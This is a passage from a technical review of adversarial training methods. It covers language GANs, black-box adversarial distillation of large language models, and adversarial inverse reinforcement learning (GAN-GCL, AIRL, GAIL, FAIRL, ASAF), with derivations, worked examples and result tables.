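Later evidence is slightly more favourable to GANs. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes ScratchGAN, which did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure of overall similarity to real text, across a range of temperatures. However, its sentences were less consistent locally, and the maximum-likelihood samples appeared more diverse on another measure.

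Lowering the temperature works for text because unrealistic sentences mostly come from unlikely words, which a lower temperature removes. It would not help the generator fitted to two peaks. A temperature of 0.1 would reduce the wide fit's standard deviation from 3.2 to 1 but leave its centre at 0, so 68% of its samples would fall in the gap. The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for a generator whose most probable outputs are unrealistic. An autoregressive text model rarely has this problem, because it can represent many separate peaks.

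### Large language models and discriminators

Adversarial training of text generators has returned as a way to distil large language models. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If a company sells access to the teacher but hides the teacher's output probabilities, the student can learn only from the teacher's answers. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning on those answers, which is maximum likelihood training.

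Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation. The method first fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, and trains a discriminator at the same time. It then repeats these steps:

1. The student writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with a single numerical output, scores each of them.
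3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
4. The discriminator trains to score the teacher's answer above the student's.

The discriminator D takes the prompt and an answer, and its loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)). It isn't given the student's probability for the answer, although this is easy to compute, so it is an ordinary discriminator rather than the structured one from 2016.

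The experiment is still relevant to the capacity argument. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best possible score for this loss is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. The student's average reward is then the negative of the reverse KL divergence, up to a constant. So with an ideal discriminator, the student would follow the same objective as the generator in the 2016 paper, apart from practical adjustments to the reinforcement learning.

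Ye and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a toy problem similar to the two-peak example, with a single normal distribution as the student and a mixture of several as the teacher. Supervised training spread the student over all the possible outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks it could reach.

The main experiment used about 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to train students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 50.8 after adversarial distillation. The teacher scored 51.7. On all four test sets, all five students scored highest after adversarial distillation. Human judges also chose the adversarially trained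 students' answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

Length may explain part of this gain. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 414 tokens (words or pieces of words) after adversarial distillation and 320 after fine-tuning, while the teacher's averaged 329. GPT-4o was told to reward detail, which favours longer answers.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judging models. They also tested training the discriminator with half of each batch drawn from a pool of the student's earlier answers. The table gives averages over four test sets.

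| Student | Judge | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial | Adversarial with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

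Standard adversarial distillation beat fine-tuning on average in every row, but the margin ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points and depended heavily on the judge. The pool added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

The pool addresses the same instability that the structured discriminator was meant to reduce. An ordinary discriminator has to keep relearning its scores as the student changes, and the pool slows this change by mixing in old answers.

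The structured discriminator uses the student's density directly, which could be difficult for long answers. If the tokens in a 400-token answer have an average log-probability of −1, its log q is about −400. The learned part of the discriminator would have to match this to within a few units, or the output would be almost exactly 0 or 1 regardless of the answer's quality.

A simpler method casts doubt on whether the discriminator is necessary at all. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, collected one answer per prompt from the original student before any training. After a short period of fine-tuning, they trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to these fixed ones, using the loss

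−log σ(β log[q_θ(y⁺)/q_w(y⁺)] − β log[q_θ(y⁻)/q_w(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer, y⁻ is the original student's answer, q_θ is the student in training, q_w is a frozen copy of the student from the end of fine-tuning, and β is a constant. This method does use the generator's density, since the student's own probabilities replace the discriminator's score.

SODA matched or beat adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. It trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory. Much of the benefit of adversarial distillation may therefore come from showing the student examples of its own inferior answers, which doesn't require continually training a discriminator alongside it.

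### Which generators benefit?

The argument for adversarial training is strongest when realistic samples matter more than varied ones and the generator, such as a shallow flow, can't avoid producing samples in the gaps in the data. For example, a robot that always passes an obstacle on the left succeeds, but one that averages left and right hits it. The argument is weak for autoregressive text models, which can trade variety for quality by lowering the temperature. It fails when the aim is to predict unseen data, because maximum likelihood optimises for that directly.

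A proper test of the 2016 proposal would train the same generator in three ways (by maximum likelihood, with an ordinary discriminator, and with a structured discriminator) and compare sample quality at equal diversity. Flow contrastive estimation comes closest to this test, but it uses a different loss for the generator, and its image experiments started from a flow already trained by maximum likelihood.

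Another reason to train adversarially is to learn the cost itself. Maximum likelihood also yields a kind of cost, −log q, but it is limited to what the generator's family of distributions can express. For a cloned policy, −log q describes which actions the demonstrator took in the original environment, but it is little help in predicting what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed.

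## How did adversarial inverse reinforcement learning grow out of it?

Fu and colleagues were the first to run the 2016 construction, which they named GAN-GCL. It did well on only the easiest of their four simulated control tasks. They attributed this to its discriminator, which classified whole trajectories, and developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), whose discriminator classifies single steps. AIRL imitates far better than GAN-GCL, and one version learned rewards that still worked after the environment changed. However, the best cost for a single-step discriminator depends on the generator, so AIRL loses the independence from the generator that Finn and colleagues hoped would stabilise training.

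### Why whole trajectories are hard to classify

Fu and colleagues gave GAN-GCL 50 demonstrations of each task and measured how much true reward each resulting policy collected. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, GAN-GCL's policies scored 83% on a pendulum task, 35% with a four-legged "ant", 11% with a running half-cheetah and 1% with a swimming robot.

Fu and colleagues report that a discriminator over trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. One reason is that each demonstration supplies only one positive example, and a network can memorise a set of fifty. If each of those fifty demonstrations had 1,000 steps, a discriminator over single steps would have 50,000 positive examples, although neighbouring steps resemble each other.

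Small errors also add up over a trajectory. An average error of 0.01 per step comes to 10 over 1,000 steps, which is enough to move the discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.99995. And because each trajectory has a single label, the classification loss doesn't indicate which of the 1,000 actions showed that it came from the policy.

The trajectory version can still work despite these difficulties. Guided cost learning had already succeeded with whole trajectories on a real robot, helped by extra penalties on the cost and a simpler kind of policy. Fu and colleagues tested only one implementation, with a small discriminator network.

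### The single-step discriminator

The simplest form of AIRL applies the structured discriminator to one state s and one action a, with a learned function f_θ that absorbs log Z, as in GAN-GCL:

D_θ(s,a) = exp(f_θ(s,a)) / (exp(f_θ(s,a)) + π(a|s)) = σ(f_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s))

The training data are individual steps, half from the demonstrations and half from the policy.

The policy's reward for a step is the discriminator's log-odds:

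log D_θ(s,a) − log(1 − D_θ(s,a)) = f_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Over an episode, this sums to the total f_θ plus the entropy of the actions. The policy in guided cost learning has the same objective, with f_θ as the negative cost. The entropy covers only the actions, which is correct when the environment involves chance.

If training ends with the policy matching the expert, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which means that exp(f_θ(s,a)) equals the expert's policy π_E(a|s). For an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy policy, this gives

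f⋆(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The difference Q − V is the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the overall value of the state. If the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, f⋆ is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second.

Recovering log π_E as the reward is disappointing, because behavioural cloning also estimates it. Fu and colleagues describe such a reward as entangled with the environment's dynamics, and they changed the form of f_θ to address this entanglement.

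### Does the gradient still match?

Fu and colleagues also set out to prove that AIRL's discriminator follows the maximum-entropy IRL gradient, as Finn and colleagues had done for trajectories. Write 𝔼_E for an average over the expert's steps and 𝔼_μ for one over an equal mixture of the expert's steps and the policy's. The direction in which the discriminator changes f_θ is then

𝔼_E[∇f_θ] − 𝔼_μ[ exp(f_θ) / (½exp(f_θ) + ½π(a|s)) · ∇f_θ ]

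Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by ρ_π(s), the share of time that the policy spends in state s, changes the numerator to exp(f_θ(s,a)) ρ_π(s). This product takes the place of the model's distribution over states and actions in an importance-sampling estimate. The expression then has the form of guided cost learning's gradient.

The two gradients agree only if this numerator is the true distribution of states and actions under the best policy for the reward f_θ. This requires that the policy has reached its optimum and that exp(f_θ) sums to one over the actions in every state. Fu and colleagues state only the first condition, and most rewards don't satisfy the second.

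For example, suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy under the entropy-regularised objective takes them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. If the expert does the same, the reward explains the expert perfectly and the likelihood gradient is zero. But exp(f_θ) is 2.72 and 1, which add up to 3.72 instead of 1, so the discriminator outputs 0.79 for both actions when it should output 1/2. Training lowers the two values of f_θ to −0.31 and −1.31, the logarithms of the two probabilities. The policy stays the same, but f_θ now equals the advantage instead of the reward.

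Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, found that the gradients coincide only if the policy also matches the expert. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, reaches the same conclusion and extends it to GAN-GCL. If they are right, the proof applies only at the end of training.

Part of the mismatch is the factor of one half from self-contrastive estimation, which applies here when exp(f_θ) equals the policy's probabilities. It changes only the size of the gradient. The more serious problem is that nothing keeps exp(f_θ) normalised during training.

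### The missing state distribution

The single-step discriminator also fills in the wrong density. A discriminator of state–action pairs compares how often the expert and the policy produce each pair, and the policy produces a pair with frequency ρ_π(s) π(a|s). AIRL supplies only π(a|s). To see the consequence, set the log-odds of the best possible discriminator equal to AIRL's:

log [ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s)] − log [ρ_π(s) π(a|s)] = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

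The terms in log π(a|s) cancel, which leaves

f⋆(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

The second term compares how often the expert and the policy visit the state. It disappears when the policy matches the expert, but until then the best f depends on the policy. *f-IRL* derives the same dependence, although its printed formula omits a logarithm.

The trajectory version avoids this problem because the transition probabilities cancel. The frequency of a single state depends on every action that could have led to it, so it has no simple formula and doesn't cancel. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore treats AIRL's discriminator as a local surrogate for the trajectory-level one.

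In a small example of this effect, an agent starts at a fork, goes left or right, and then spends one step on the road it chose, where only one action is possible. The expert goes left 90% of the time. The table gives the best f for two policies.

| State and action | Policy goes left 50% of the time | Policy goes left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, go left | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Fork, go right | −2.30 | −2.30 |
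| On the left road | +0.59 | 0 |
| On the right road | −1.61 | 0 |

The values at the fork are the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1, which on their own would lead the policy to go left 90% of the time. The values on the two roads also favour left, so a policy that optimises fully against the middle column overshoots and goes left 98.8% of the time. In the next round, the left road is too common and the right road too rare, so the best f pushes the policy the other way. Full optimisation then returns the policy to exactly 50%, and the cycle repeats for ever.

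A trajectory-level discriminator avoids this cycle. Its best f is log 0.9 for the left route and log 0.1 for the right one, whatever the policy does, so the policy reaches 90% in the first round.

Smaller policy updates prevent the cycle. In the fork example, a policy that moves only half as far in log-odds reaches 90% in one update. Fu and colleagues trained their policies with trust region policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update.

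Arenz and Neumann argue that AIRL doesn't need small policy updates. They derive the same f⋆ differently, as a reward that stays fixed while the policy trains. They prove in their first lemma that if a new policy does better than the old one on this reward plus entropy, it is also closer to the expert in reverse KL divergence, however large the update.

The fork is a counterexample to the lemma. With the f computed for the 98.8% policy, going left half the time scores 0.49 and going left 98.8% of the time scores −0.13. Yet switching to the higher-scoring policy raises the reverse KL divergence from 0.07 to 0.51. The error seems to be in the penalty for changing the policy. The bound behind the lemma depends on the divergence between whole trajectories, which is a sum over steps, but the published derivation uses an average over steps. With the sum, the policy in the example would move directly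 to 90%.

Researchers also disagree about what AIRL minimises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) substitutes the optimal discriminator into AIRL's policy reward and obtains log [ρ_E(s)π_E(a|s)] − log [ρ_π(s)π(a|s)]. The average of this reward under the policy is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so the paper concludes that AIRL minimises that divergence. *f-IRL* objects that f then changes with the policy and can't be a fixed reward. Both points are sound. A small policy update lowers the reverse KL divergence if the discriminator is optimal, but the f used in that update is not yet the expert's reward.

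The state term helps the policy even though it contaminates the reward. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) had already observed that an ordinary discriminator's output combines an action ratio with a state ratio, and argued that a policy needs both. The state ratio is low in states that the policy visits often and the expert rarely visits, so it discourages the policy from drifting there. Behavioural cloning has no equivalent signal, which is why its errors compound.

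Fu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in their appendix. A learned reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, so the final reward may be hard to optimise from scratch. The state term partly explains this. In the fork example, the 1.61 penalty for being on the right road vanishes once the policy no longer goes there too often. Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator for both AIRL and GAN-GCL on policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. The state ratio then compares the expert with an average of recent policies, which changes more slowly than the current policy.

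Another remedy is to estimate the state ratio separately. Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, train one classifier on states alone and insert its log-odds into a second, structured classifier. In the fork example, an ideal first classifier would supply the +0.59 and −1.61, leaving f at 0 on both roads whatever the policy did. Uchibe and Doya show that AIRL's discriminator is a special case of theirs. In tests with a robot arm reaching for a target, the extra classifier was vital when the learner and the expert started from different states. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the state ratio never disappears completely in that situation.

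### Separating the reward from the shaping

Even at equilibrium, f is the advantage and not the reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned parts, using the next state s′ as well:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less. The function g is meant to be the reward, and h to capture everything else.

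The second part takes its form from reward shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the best policy, for any function Φ of the state. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the values of Φ at the start and the end. The bridge toll and refund from the first section are an example with γ = 1. No other kind of change is certain to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown. Because shaping does preserve it, demonstrations from a single environment generally can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

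A reward that depends only on the state can transfer to new dynamics because it does not encode where each action used to lead. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. From a central state, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Returning from A gives a reward of 1, and returning from B gives −1. A learned reward could instead give +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, and produce the same best policy in this environment. If the two actions then swap destinations, the learned reward still favors a, which now leads to B, so the agent receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip. A reward for being in A would lead the agent to choose b, which now leads to A.

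With g restricted to states, Fu and colleagues proved that training recovers the truth up to a constant: g equals the true reward r and h equals the value function V. To see why, note that in a deterministic environment the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has exactly the form of the split. The proof requires three things besides determinism:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The discriminator reaches the equilibrium value of f.
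- The environment connects its states closely enough. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links have to join all the states.

Without enough links, a program could move some amount from g to h without changing f on any possible step. *f-IRL* describes the linking condition as mild.

The equilibrium requirement is harder to dismiss. Before equilibrium, the best f includes log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)], which is itself a function of the state. Repeating the argument with this term included gives

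g(s) = r(s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)] + constant

Because g depends only on the state, it can't include the advantage, but it can still include the log ratio of the expert's state visits to the policy's. If training stops while the policy still visits some state five times as often as the expert does, g is too low there by ln 5, or about 1.61.

### Results on imitation

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAN-GCL and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method that trains a policy against an ordinary discriminator. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, which the three methods never received. The table gives average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

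| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

Fu and colleagues describe GAN-GCL as ineffective on every task except the pendulum. That is fair for two of the other tasks but slightly harsh for the ant, where GAN-GCL closed about a third of the performance gap between a random policy and the expert.

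AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. AIRL did better on two tasks and GAIL on the other two, and the paper's table does not show how much the results varied between runs. Using the policy's density in the discriminator therefore brought no clear benefit for imitation. Fu and colleagues instead conclude that inferring a reward need not be less efficient than imitating directly, contrary to what some researchers had believed.

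The comparison between AIRL and GAN-GCL supports the move to single steps, but the two methods also used different networks. GAN-GCL used a two-layer network for its discriminator, while AIRL used a linear function for g and a two-layer network for h. The different networks alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 1,839.8 against −670.7.

Restricting the reward to states made imitation worse on every task. The return fell slightly on three of them and by half on Half-Cheetah. Such a drop would be expected if the true reward depends partly on the actions, because a state-only g can't represent that part.

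### Results on transfer

The transfer tests are closer to the purpose of inferring a reward. In each test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on that reward.

The smallest test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in one state earned a reward of 1. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new random transitions. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on that did only marginally better than a random one after the transitions changed.

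The other two tests involved continuous control. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side afterwards. In the second, the ant learned to run on four legs, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table again gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
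|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | No reward transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

State-only AIRL was the only method that solved either task. In the maze, it did almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. None of the other methods moved the disabled ant forward, but with state-only AIRL it learned to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant had moved sideways. Its return was still only 41% of what the true reward produced, so the learned reward was useful but did not accurately reproduce the true one.

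The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in whether g can depend on the action. Restricting g to the state raised the ant's return from −41.4 to 130.3. GAN-GCL's low scores are weak evidence of how well its rewards transfer, since it had not learned the original tasks properly, and Fu and colleagues accept that it could presumably learn transferable rewards in principle. GAIL's scores come from reusing a policy, because its discriminator supplies no reward to retrain on once it outputs 1/2 everywhere. The experiments did not include an ordinary discriminator with the same split into g and h, so they can't separate the effect of the log π(a|s) term from that of the state-only restriction.

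## Do later reward learners need the special discriminator?

Later methods mostly don't need the structured discriminator for imitation. An optimal ordinary discriminator gives the policy the same signal, and in a comparison of hundreds of thousands of trained agents, adding the policy's density to the discriminator made imitation worse. The structured form is still useful for storing a reward, because its network represents the cost itself rather than a comparison with one particular policy. This advantage is smaller than Finn and colleagues claimed, since anyone who knows the policy's density can extract the same cost from an ordinary discriminator.

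### How GAIL arrives at an ordinary discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) came out a few months before the equivalence paper. Ho and Ermon pointed out that the cost IRL produces doesn't directly specify how a robot should act. They therefore worked out which policy would result from running IRL and then reinforcement learning, and looked for a way to learn that policy directly.

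Their version of IRL chooses the cost c that solves

max over c: [min over π: 𝔼_π[c] − H(π)] − 𝔼_E[c] − ψ(c)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions, and 𝔼_π and 𝔼_E are averages over the policy's steps and the expert's steps. The last term, ψ(c), is a regulariser that penalises some costs more than others. The best cost is low for the expert and high for every other policy.

Ho and Ermon proved that if ψ is constant, so that no cost is penalised, the resulting policy visits every state–action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Each c(s,a) acts as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces this for one pair. Exact matching is useless in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most pairs and the policy could never visit them.

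GAIL uses a regulariser that tolerates small mismatches. It allows only negative costs, and for those it equals

ψ(c) = 𝔼_E[−c − log(1 − exp(c))]

When this goes into the IRL objective, the two terms in 𝔼_E[c] cancel. Writing the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1, then gives

𝔼_π[c] − 𝔼_E[c] − ψ(c) = 𝔼_π[log(1 − D)] + 𝔼_E[log D]

The right-hand side is the negative of the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, so finding the best cost is the same as training an ordinary classifier on single steps. (Ho and Ermon swap the labels, so their D is 1 − D in the notation used here.) With the best classifier, the policy minimises twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its state–action frequencies and the expert's, minus λ times the policy's entropy, where λ is a constant chosen by the experimenter.

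In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, which was reaching with an arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as was needed to train the expert on the true reward.

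### Does GAIL's policy optimise a maximum-entropy cost?

Finn and colleagues claimed that GAIL's policy optimises a cost learned through maximum-entropy IRL. They also claimed that this cost stays hidden inside the discriminator and "cannot be recovered", so that only the policy remains at the end.

The argument for the first claim is that both kinds of discriminator have the same optimum. The log-odds of a perfect discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), equal log(p/q) whether the network learned the whole ratio or was given q by the program. A policy that uses these log-odds as its reward therefore gets the same reward from either discriminator, and its average reward is the negative of guided cost learning's policy loss, up to a constant.

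GAIL differs from this in two ways. It rewards the policy with −log(1 − D) instead of the log-odds, so it minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the reverse KL divergence. Ho and Ermon also removed the entropy term used in maximum-entropy IRL, by setting its weight λ to zero, on every task except the reaching one.

Ho and Ermon's own derivation supports the claim in another sense, since it starts from maximum causal entropy IRL. But the regulariser changes the cost. Take an expert who chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time:

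| Method | Policy's choice of the common action | Rare action's cost minus common action's |
|---|---|---|
| IRL without a regulariser | 80% | 1.39 |
| GAIL's objective, λ = 1 | 61% | 0.43 |
| GAIL's objective, λ = 0 | 80% | 0 |

With λ = 1, the cost still contains some information about the expert, but the policy no longer matches the expert. The policy matches perfectly when λ = 0, but the cost is then flat. So GAIL's policy optimises an IRL cost, but not the one guided cost learning would find.

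### Can an ordinary discriminator give back the cost?

The second claim is wrong whenever the policy's density q is available. Adding log q to an optimal discriminator's log-odds gives log p, the log of the expert's density, which equals the negative cost up to a constant. For example, if the expert's proportions are (0.8, 0.2) and the policy's are (0.5, 0.5), the log-odds are 0.47 and −0.92. Adding log 0.5 to each gives −0.22 and −1.61, the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2.

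This works even when the discriminator has become flat. Once the policy matches the expert, the log-odds are zero and the recovered cost is −log q. This cost contains no information beyond the policy itself, and the same is true of a structured discriminator's cost.

For GAIL itself, which classifies single steps, the calculation gives

log D − log(1 − D) + log π(a|s) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)]

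This is the function that the simplest form of AIRL learns. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) proves that AIRL's discriminator has this optimum for any policy. One could also fit AIRL's split into a state reward g and a shaping function h to the recovered values after training. Rewards transfer because of that split, so transfer doesn't strictly require a structured discriminator, though no experiment described here has tried fitting the split afterwards.

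The structure does affect storage, because a structured discriminator's network can be saved by itself, while an ordinary discriminator has to be saved with the policy it was trained against. Combining the ordinary discriminator from the example with a later policy whose proportions were (0.8, 0.2) would give a cost difference of 2.77 instead of 1.39.

The special structure also matters before the discriminator is optimal. Suppose the policy overshoots from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and the discriminator has not yet been retrained. An ordinary discriminator still gives rewards of 0.47 and −0.92, which push the policy further in the wrong direction. A structured one with the correct cost gives −0.12 and +0.69, which push it back.

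### Rewards and divergences

The choice of reward formula is separate from the choice of discriminator. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, by Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, links each formula to a divergence between the expert's state–action frequencies and the policy's, and introduces a new formula, FAIRL. The table applies four formulas to the same example, with the expert at (0.8, 0.2), the policy at (0.5, 0.5) and an optimal discriminator. Here h is the discriminator's log-odds.

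| Reward | Method | Common action | Rare action | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | 0.96 | 0.34 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | AIRL | 0.47 | −0.92 | Reverse KL |
| log D | None | −0.49 | −1.25 | Reverse KL minus twice Jensen–Shannon |
| −h exp(h) | FAIRL | −0.75 | 0.37 | Forward KL |

FAIRL's reward is higher for the rare action, although the policy already chooses that action too often. Its average under the policy does equal the negative of the forward KL divergence:

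𝔼_q[−(p/q) log(p/q)] = −𝔼_p[log(p/q)] = −KL(p‖q)

However, this equation assumes that the discriminator adjusts as the policy changes, but a policy update holds it fixed. With a fixed discriminator, the reward that lowers the forward KL divergence is exp(h), which is 1.6 for the common action and 0.4 for the rare one. FAIRL's formula favours more expert-like actions only when h is below −1, so it can move a poor policy towards the expert but pushes a good one away.

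The sign of the reward also matters when episodes can end early. If the policy matches the expert, D is 1/2, and the reward for each further step is 0.69 under GAIL's formula, −0.69 under log D and zero under AIRL's. GAIL's formula therefore rewards a walking robot for staying upright, whether or not it walks like the expert. Under log D, the robot can get a higher total reward by falling over, because that ends the episode and stops the negative rewards.

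Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that this bias is large. In tasks with variable episode lengths, GAIL's formula did much better than the others, but the advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an "absorbing state", a dummy state that continues each episode after it ends. FAIRL did much worse than the other formulas, mostly with off-policy algorithms, which learn from old experience as well as new. Orsini and colleagues suspect that FAIRL's exponential term produces extreme values, and clipping the rewards helped. The reversed sign near the optimum could be another cause.

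### A test of the density term

Orsini and colleagues also tested the structured discriminator directly. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, including simulated walking robots and a five-fingered hand that opens a door or hammers a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. They picked the settings at random, so each option was combined with many others, and scored each option by how well the best 5% of agents using it performed on average during training.

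Of AIRL's two changes to the discriminator, subtracting log π(a|s) significantly reduced performance, and adding the shaping term made little difference. The best overall configuration used AIRL's reward formula with an ordinary discriminator, without either change.

Orsini and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to one off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic. Their program compared the demonstrations with a pool of at least 300,000 past steps but used the current policy's action probabilities in the discriminator, so the discriminator's density did not match the samples. In the two-action example, if the pool has proportions (0.5, 0.5) and the current policy (0.8, 0.2), the best fit gives a cost difference of 2.77 instead of 1.39. This value changes with every policy update, although the structure was meant to make the learned cost independent of the policy.

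Guided cost learning avoids this error by using the average density of all the policies in its pool, which Orsini and colleagues did not try. It is hard to avoid the error by shrinking the pool instead, because they found that the largest pools worked best.

Continuous actions may add to the difficulty. Under a normal distribution, an action five standard deviations from the mean has a log-density 12.5 below the peak. If the policy has become confident in a slightly wrong action, the subtracted log π term alone can identify the expert's step, and the network then learns little from that step.

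Two of the four reinforcement learning algorithms in the study couldn't use the structured discriminator because their policies are deterministic. All the off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction with the environment than the one that is nearly on-policy, so requiring a computable, up-to-date policy density rules out some of the most sample-efficient algorithms.

Orsini and colleagues measured only imitation and never trained a new policy on a learned reward. They also point out that Fu and colleagues introduced the two changes to make rewards transferable. The imitation result therefore doesn't contradict the transfer results for AIRL.

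Other details mattered at least as much as the form of the discriminator. Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. On harder tasks, the discriminator needed regularisation, and standard methods such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) worked nearly as well as methods designed for GANs.

The best reward formula also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's worked best when another program had produced them, and GAIL's when people had. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, while AIRL's reverse KL divergence is infinite if the policy does anything the expert never does. The human demonstrations varied in length, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so a perfect match may have been impossible. Only two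 tasks had usable human data, so the evidence for a general rule is limited.

### Replacing the cost with a policy

Barde and colleagues kept the structured discriminator and removed the reinforcement learning. In their method, adversarial soft advantage fitting (ASAF), the discriminator contains two policies:

D(τ) = ∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / (∏ₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + ∏ₜ π_G(aₜ|sₜ))

The policy π_G generated the latest trajectories and stays fixed, while π̃ is trainable. The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in guided cost learning. Since π̃ is a policy, its probabilities already add up to one, so the discriminator needs no Z.

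Barde and colleagues prove that the best π̃ reproduces the expert's trajectories whatever π_G is. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the next policy. The algorithm copies π̃ into π_G, collects new trajectories and repeats. It relies on an optimum that doesn't depend on the generator, the property Finn and colleagues hoped would stabilise GANs, but it doesn't learn a separate cost function.

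ASAF is closer to behavioural cloning than its adversarial form suggests. The gradient of its loss is

−𝔼_E[(1 − D) ∇log π̃(τ)] + 𝔼_G[D ∇log π̃(τ)]

where log π̃(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions and 𝔼_G averages over the trajectories of π_G. At the start of each round, π̃ equals π_G and D is 1/2. The second average is then zero, because ∇log π̃ averages to zero over a policy's own actions. What remains is half the gradient of behavioural cloning. This is self-contrastive estimation again, with a policy as the model.

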